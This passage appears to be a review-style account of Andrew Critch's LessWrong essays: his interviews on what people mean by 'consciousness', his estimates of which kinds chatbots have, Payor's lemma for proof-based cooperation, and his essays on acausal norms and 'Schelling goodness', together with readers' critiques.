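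Critch's method also made people seem to disagree more than they did. When someone had several ideas of consciousness, he kept talking to them until they were fairly committed to one. A commenter compared this to asking for the most important thing about a car. Someone might say that it gets you from one place to another, but they wouldn't define a car that way. A person who thought that consciousness included both emotion and self-awareness would appear in Critch's list under only one of them.

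Critch replied that he was confident that whatever people call consciousness is a process in matter, and that anyone who doubted this should also doubt his conclusion. People had described coherent processes that almost certainly occur in the brain, and he preferred to believe them rather than assume that they had all failed to describe something deeper. He considered the "hard problem of consciousness", the puzzle of why brain activity comes with experience at all, to be largely a dispute about a word, in which people agree that consciousness is valuable but disagree about what it is.

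This does not answer the objection. Paradiddle also accepted that consciousness is a physical process, but people can refer to something physical without knowing how it works, as they referred to water before anyone knew its chemical composition. The coherence of the answers suggests that people had noticed something real in themselves, but it doesn't show that they meant this by "consciousness". Their surprise doesn't settle the matter either, since people might be just as surprised by one another's theories.

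To help decide between the two readings, Critch could have asked the person who named balance whether someone too dizzy to tell up from down is still conscious. If the person said yes, balance was only a clue to consciousness or a theory about it. If they said no, they were using the word differently. Critch did not report asking such a question.

### What surveys have found

In 2022 Michael Graziano and Isaac Ray Christian asked 202 members of the public, "In your own words, what is consciousness?" 89% described it as something receptive, such as knowing, perceiving, being aware or experiencing. Only 33% mentioned making decisions or controlling behaviour, 19% being awake or alert, and 6% memory. So when people can choose their own words, most use the kind of word that Critch asked his interviewees to avoid. The 89% figure overstates how much they agree, because knowing a fact and feeling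 a pain both count as receptive.

Ordinary speakers may not share the philosophers' concept, though. In 2010 the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot to people with and without training in philosophy, and asked whether it saw red and whether it felt pain. Philosophers tended to say it did neither, while other people tended to say it saw red but did not feel pain. Seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so someone with that concept should give the same answer to both questions. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people lack this concept.

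Other philosophers, including Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols, questioned this conclusion. People may say that a robot "sees" red and mean only that it detects the colour, as a camera does, not that it experiences anything. The dispute gives firm support to neither Critch nor Paradiddle. If Sytsma and Machery are right, phenomenal consciousness is not the obvious meaning that Paradiddle took it to be, but their results do not show that the word has 17 meanings either.

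*The End of Consciousness*, a personal reflection on the state of the science, complains that researchers, too, keep confusing subjective experience with general processes of thought and perception. This supports Critch's view that the word causes confusion, but it also assumes that the research has one proper subject, subjective experience, and is missing it.

### Two camps instead of seventeen

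At about the same time as Critch, Rafael Harth (2023) offered a simpler explanation of why these conversations fail. In *Why it’s so hard to talk about Consciousness*, he wrote that people fall into two camps with different intuitions about what needs explaining.

If a friend tells you that he has a headache, you only know for certain that he said so, since he may be making it up to be left alone. People in Harth's first camp treat their own experiences in nearly the same way. They think that once scientists can explain why a brain produces the claim "I have a headache", little or nothing is left to explain. People in the second camp think the headache itself is what needs explaining, because nobody can be wrong about having an experience. Harth's main example of the first camp is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and the main example of the second is David Chalmers, who is known for the hard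 problem of consciousness.

This account helps explain the trouble with Critch's interviews. A request for the parts and processes of consciousness makes sense to the first camp, but people in the second camp can only answer by describing something else, such as what accompanies the experience or what might cause it. Harth later commented that about half of all people mean mostly the same thing by "consciousness", and that Critch's 17 answers are compatible with this, given how he collected them.

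Harth had no systematic survey either. He relied on wide reading, including every LessWrong discussion tagged as about consciousness, and he made up his main example of a failed conversation. He also cited Chalmers's estimate that about two-thirds of researchers belong to something like the second camp, for which Chalmers mentioned only "informal surveys". Still, Harth's account explains why people fail to understand each other even after trying to define their terms, whereas Critch's implies that good definitions would solve most of the problem.

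The camps also disagree about morality. The second camp tends to think that moral value depends mostly or entirely on conscious states. This is awkward for the first camp, which expects consciousness to have fuzzy boundaries, so there may be no fact about whether some animal or machine is conscious. Critch's proposal to drop the word and ask which mental processes people value therefore suits the first camp better. To someone in the second camp, it leaves out the main question of whether anyone experiences those processes.

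### Readers who liked the idea but not the evidence

The essay did well on LessWrong. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called it outstanding and said the idea of a conflationary alliance was new to him, though the interviews mostly confirmed what he already believed. In the site's annual review, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that he often returned to the essay and that it had helped resolve his confusion about consciousness. He thought the idea of conflationary alliances also applied to words such as "alignment", "safety" and "intelligence".

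Another reviewer, who gave the essay a vote of −1, agreed with Paradiddle that the conclusion did not follow from the interviews and called the method misleading. The reviewer still thought a conflationary alliance was probably real, because people use consciousness to decide who matters morally and so have a reason to fight over the word. A reader who had also voted slightly against Critch's essay because of its methods gave Harth's post +9.

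Even the critics tended to accept the idea for which Critch had given the least support. They may be right, since the incentive they describe is real. But the idea is a plausible guess about how people behave, and nobody in these discussions had tested it.

### Which kinds do chatbots have?

In November 2024, Critch applied his list to the leading chatbots of the time, ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 and Gemini, in *LLM chatbots have ~half of the kinds of “consciousness” that humans believe in* (Critch, 2024). LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind these chatbots.

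Critch was at least 90% sure that chatbots had each of eight kinds of consciousness: introspection, purpose, coherence, perception of perception, awareness of awareness, the link between symbols and their meanings, a sense of which thoughts are one's own, and memory of memory. He gave about even odds to each of six more, including complex emotions, alertness, and pleasure and pain. He was about 75% sure that chatbots lacked each of the remaining three: balance, a sense of where one's limbs are, and the feeling of being awake. "Half" refers to the eight he was most confident about. His estimates imply that chatbots had about 11 of the 17.

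Most of his examples were simple conversations. To test awareness of awareness, he suggested asking a chatbot whether a man named Andrew could ever have lifted his pet Labrador into a car. After it says yes, the user reveals that Andrew was two years old when the dog died, and asks whether the chatbot knew this when it first answered. It will usually say, correctly, that it did not. But a commenter pointed out that the chatbot can tell from the conversation that the user mentioned Andrew's age only later. It can work out the right answer without access to its own earlier state.

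Critch replied that he was not relying on conversations alone. When a language model writes a word, it can draw on numbers it computed while processing earlier words, as well as on the words themselves, so it has a partly private record of its own processing. Several commenters accepted that this design makes introspection possible but doubted that chatbots introspect much when describing themselves. One asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think of a secret word, then continued the same conversation in different ways. Claude named "telescope" in one version and gave hints towards a paperclip in another. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, which may explain the difference, but the result does not suggest that Claude had settled on a word.

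Critch also changed some of the definitions. In the interviews, two people had described the *feeling* that a word refers to something real. For chatbots, he instead counted the ability to learn a new symbol during a conversation and report its meaning. A commenter objected that this skips the difficult question of how a system's symbols get any meaning at all. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had argued in 1990 that symbols need a connection to the senses to have meaning.

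One reader defended Critch by suggesting he meant only that chatbots can store and use information about their own states, not that they feel anything. That claim is reasonable, but Critch had written that the models "experience" each of the eight kinds. If he meant the weaker claim, he was using one word for two different things, which he had warned against.

His advice depends less on these estimates. Critch expected many people to become convinced that chatbots are conscious, often because they had correctly noticed a mental process they valued. He wanted people to negotiate over which processes deserve protection, in animals and machines as well as humans, instead of fighting over who is really conscious. He also worried that people who base their sense of worth on being the only conscious species may lose some of their will to survive when they change their minds about AI. Many readers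 disliked the essay, as he acknowledged in a note two days later. He predicted that many more people would reach similar conclusions within three to five years.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, took nearly the opposite approach by choosing one meaning, phenomenal consciousness, and combining 13 views about what would count as evidence for it. They found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it was against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In their model, a system's ability to represent itself can be evidence that it has experiences, whereas Critch would treat that ability as one of the things people mean by "consciousness".

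## Can parties cooperate by reasoning about each other?

Critch wanted rival companies and states to strike bargains. Three of his 2023 essays deal with an abstract version of that problem, in which each party has to decide by reasoning about what the others will do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each instead of 2. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

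The situation changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with copies of itself, but then a trivial difference between two programs would prevent cooperation. LaVictoire, Christiano, Herreshoff and colleagues (2014) showed that programs can cooperate without being nearly identical. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

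Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though it looks as if each will wait for the other and neither will find a proof. In the notation used here, □x means "x is provable" and → means "implies". The theorem is that if □x → x is provable, then x is provable. Here x is the statement "both programs cooperate". If x has a proof, each FairBot can use it to prove that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates itself. This proves □x → x, so by Löb's theorem x is provable, and the programs find the proof and cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no such proof and defects too.

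Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. Critch proved in 2016 that two FairBots with a time limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough, though one might expect them to search until time runs out and then defect.

### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023), Critch replaced the theorem with a simpler result due to James Payor:

If □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

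In a second post he explained the proof in everyday language, taking x as "everyone in the group cooperates". He called a group trustworthy if □x → x is true of it, meaning that if the group can prove it will cooperate, it will. The proof needs two rules. The first is that if a statement has a proof, the system can prove that it has one. The second is that if "a" and "a implies b" are both provable, so is "b".

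| Step | Statement | Why it follows | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If x is true, anything implies it | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Step 1 and the two rules | If the group can prove it will cooperate, it can prove it is trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's assumption | If the group can prove it is trustworthy, everyone cooperates |
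| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Step 4 has a proof, so it is provable | The group can prove it is trustworthy |
| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 | Everyone cooperates |

Critch applied the lemma to three agents, A, B and C. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, meaning that E would be true if all three could prove E. Together, these rules imply that if every agent can prove the group trustworthy, everyone cooperates. This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so E follows.

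A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 essay by Abram Demski, compared the arrangement to an assurance contract, in which people promise money to a project if enough others do the same. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

Critch described the new approach as roughly three times more efficient, based on the number of lines of logic: about 6 for the new proof and about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The shorter proof helps a person who wants to check the whole argument, but a mathematician who cites Löb's theorem without proving it also avoids most of the extra lines. Critch did not measure how quickly a program would find such a proof.

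One reader noticed that under the agents' rule, an agent that could prove that no proof of cooperation exists would cooperate for that reason. The group would pass the test because, in logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Payor replied that this can't happen, since by Löb's theorem a consistent system never proves that a statement has no proof at all. But it can prove that a statement has no proof below a certain length, so agents with limited time would need a version of the rule that guards against this.

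### From proof to probability

Payor described five related arrangements in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023). In the simplest one for a large group, everyone agrees on a trusted leader or procedure, which goes ahead only after verifying that doing so will lead everyone to cooperate. He warned that such a leader could be manipulated if the verification is unreliable. He had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem, but after writing the constructions down he realised that he could prove the theorem by the same method. He later added that his approach seemed better founded, though he could not yet explain why.

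The lemma's main advantage may be that it also works with probabilities. People, companies and states rarely have proofs about each other, only degrees of confidence, and Löb's theorem doesn't hold for degrees of confidence. For example, someone can be confident that a weather forecast is accurate without believing that it will rain.

In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski let □x mean that x has a probability above some threshold, such as 90%. Confidence can then fall with each step of reasoning. Someone who is 90% sure of a, and 90% sure that a implies b, may be only 80% sure of b. But if a *provably* implies b, then b is at least as likely as a, and Payor's proof needs only steps of this kind.

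Demski was not sure a system could reason about its own probabilities this way without contradicting itself. In November 2023 Yudhister Kumar argued that a system Paul Christiano had proposed in 2012 could do it. Kumar later added a note that his post was somewhat confused and that readers should not take it literally, though he stood by some of the intuitions. No program can compute the probabilities in Christiano's system, so it describes ideal agents rather than ones anyone could build.

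Demski returned to the subject in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, where he explained that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. A small difference in strength between two agents' logical systems can break it, even if both agents trust both systems. Payor's lemma seemed more promising to him, but he had not found a way to turn it into a general method for making decisions. Critch's rule works only in a game where everyone already knows what counts as cooperating.

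### Bargains with civilisations no one can reach

In *Acausal normalcy* (March 2023), Critch used these ideas to support a much larger claim about "acausal trade", in which two parties who cannot communicate or affect each other each do what the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. They may not even have direct evidence of each other's existence, according to LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*. In Critch's example, humans value animal welfare and a distant civilisation values beautiful paperclips. The humans make some paperclips, and the other civilisation gives some animals happy lives.

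Critch had heard that thinking about such trades had harmed some people's mental health. He blamed a preoccupation with the worst cases, such as stories about a "basilisk", an imagined being that treats its trading partners terribly. He wanted to show that the subject leads to more ordinary conclusions.

In the usual story, each civilisation simulates the other, including the other's simulation of it, and so on without end. Critch argued that writing proofs about each other would take much less computation, since Payor's lemma resolves a similar loop in six lines. He also thought it would be more efficient for a civilisation to produce something that many others value, so that they all reward it at once, than to deal with one partner at a time. Civilisations can also influence what others will tolerate by agreeing on rules and refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch concluded that agreement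 about norms matters more than any particular trade.

Critch thought people had long been working out such norms, very approximately, through moral philosophy. A philosopher who asks which rules all reflective beings would support is reasoning about other people's reasoning. He therefore expected many of the norms to be familiar.

Critch's main candidate was respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a computer network's firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "You should get my consent before entering my home" is a norm of this kind, while a rule about following each season's fashions is not. The same principle would require aliens to get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. Critch reasoned that moral beings need boundaries to exist and function, so most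 of them should find the norm agreeable. He said he was leaving a full argument for later.

Humans often break their own norms, and Critch strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the cosmic ones. He did not offer the essay as a solution to AI safety or as a reason to worry less about extinction. When a commenter objected that humanity was too unprepared for such norms to protect it, Critch agreed and added that people seemed likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

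### Where the argument leaps

Payor's lemma supports less of this than Critch suggests. The programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma can read each other's code, which is an ordinary causal connection. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the related point that AI systems can cooperate in this way without following an acausal decision theory. Humans cannot read the code of a civilisation beyond all contact. To apply the lemma, they would first have to prove that the unknown others will cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy, and Critch does not explain how they could prove this.

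The lemma also holds for any x, good or bad. It shows that circular-looking reasoning about a norm can reach an end, but it gives no reason to expect consent rather than some other norm. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* in LessWrong's annual review gave the example that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to humans, so that there would be a norm against them that no one on Earth had heard of. Human moral philosophy probably reflects human biases and conditions on Earth, so it may be a poor guide to what other civilisations accept.

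The reviewer agreed with Critch that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation and that considering all possible partners together made sense. But the reviewer doubted that proofs were the right model, because searching for them takes far too long and no one knew how to extend the method much beyond FairBots. Boundaries seemed a plausible basis for norms, but Critch had produced little mathematics to support this.

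The usual reason to be kind is that others will be kind in return, but this matters less to a powerful civilisation with little to fear. Such a civilisation might also consider humans too primitive to count, or decide that humans do not deserve cooperation because of how they treat animals. Another commenter thought that boundaries exist in practice because people can retaliate against violators, and that this protection would disappear once AI could replace human workers.

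Critch did answer a different challenge, from a commenter who asked why civilisations would need norms at all when each could work out its values and merge them with everyone else's into a single set of goals. He said merging is risky because a partner might exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share of the result. Civilisations would have to decide whether to merge, with whom and by what formula, which he considered questions about boundaries. This is a good reason to expect some rules about boundaries, but rules for merging goals would not necessarily forbid invading a weaker neighbour.

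The same commenter also suggested that if most civilisations lose control of their AI, as Critch expected humanity to do, most of the parties in this imagined society may be misaligned AI systems, whose norms would be even harder to guess.

### Schelling goodness

In February 2026 Critch offered a fuller argument for norms of this kind, this time without formal proofs between the parties. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* builds on the work of Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but not where or when, and both know the phone network is down. Critch expects most people to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each is looking for the answer the other is most likely to guess. He argues that a larger group makes everyone more confident of the popular answer, so more of them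 go there.

Critch defines the Schelling answer to a question as the most common answer a population would give if all its members were trying to give the most common answer and knew this about one another. He then applies this idea to intelligent civilisations in general, asking whether stealing is good or bad. He uses "stealing" to mean taking resources across another party's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what.

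Theft is easy to argue against, because anything that makes plans, whether a person or a whole civilisation, needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them. A society that openly encouraged theft would have to put a great deal of effort into guarding everything from everyone, which makes it hard to argue that theft is "good". Intelligent beings would notice that "bad" is easier to justify, expect others to notice this too, and settle on "bad".

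Critch does not conclude that stealing is bad, or that most civilisations avoid it. Where he grew up, everyone in some communities knew that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", although most people were having it. He also admits that simple reasoning can pick the wrong answer. If 10% of civilisations call something good for a simple reason, 20% call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% call it good for a reason too complicated for humans to follow, humans would probably guess "bad".

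Some readers doubted that everyone would see the question the same way. One suggested that a warlike civilisation would ask separately about stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders, and agree that stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that groups belong to a larger system, and that theft between groups would damage that system just as theft between individuals damages a group. He conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from outsiders or insiders, the answer might well be "outsiders". The reader found his argument about scale plausible, but noted that laws are harder to enforce between nations than between people.

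Another commenter pointed out that people who program with AI agents constantly shut them down and take back their resources. A civilisation of such agents serving one central superintelligence might think that asking permission wastes time, or might never think about stealing at all. Critch replied that his example came from studying how agents persist, not from human concern about theft. He had noticed that agents persist where others tend to respect their boundaries, and had then looked for a word for violating a boundary. A civilisation run by a single mind might still have few internal boundaries to respect.

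A reader asked whether the argument covers stealing from civilisations one has no causal contact with, since Critch had explained only why theft harms those who share a system. Critch said he expected the distinction between causal and acausal cases to disappear eventually, but he gave no detailed argument, which leaves a gap that matters for the earlier essay.

One reader asked why anyone should act on these answers. The reader thought that if people had to choose between their own moral sense and the cosmic Schelling answer, the Schelling answer itself would be to follow their moral sense. Critch agreed that it was reasonable to act on one's morality, all things considered. He suggested that the idea might help people prepare for meeting other civilisations or understand how norms form in groups on Earth. These uses are modest, and they don't solve the problem of powerful civilisations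 that the 2023 reviewer raised, since a civilisation with nothing to fear could know that everyone else's answer is "bad" and steal anyway.
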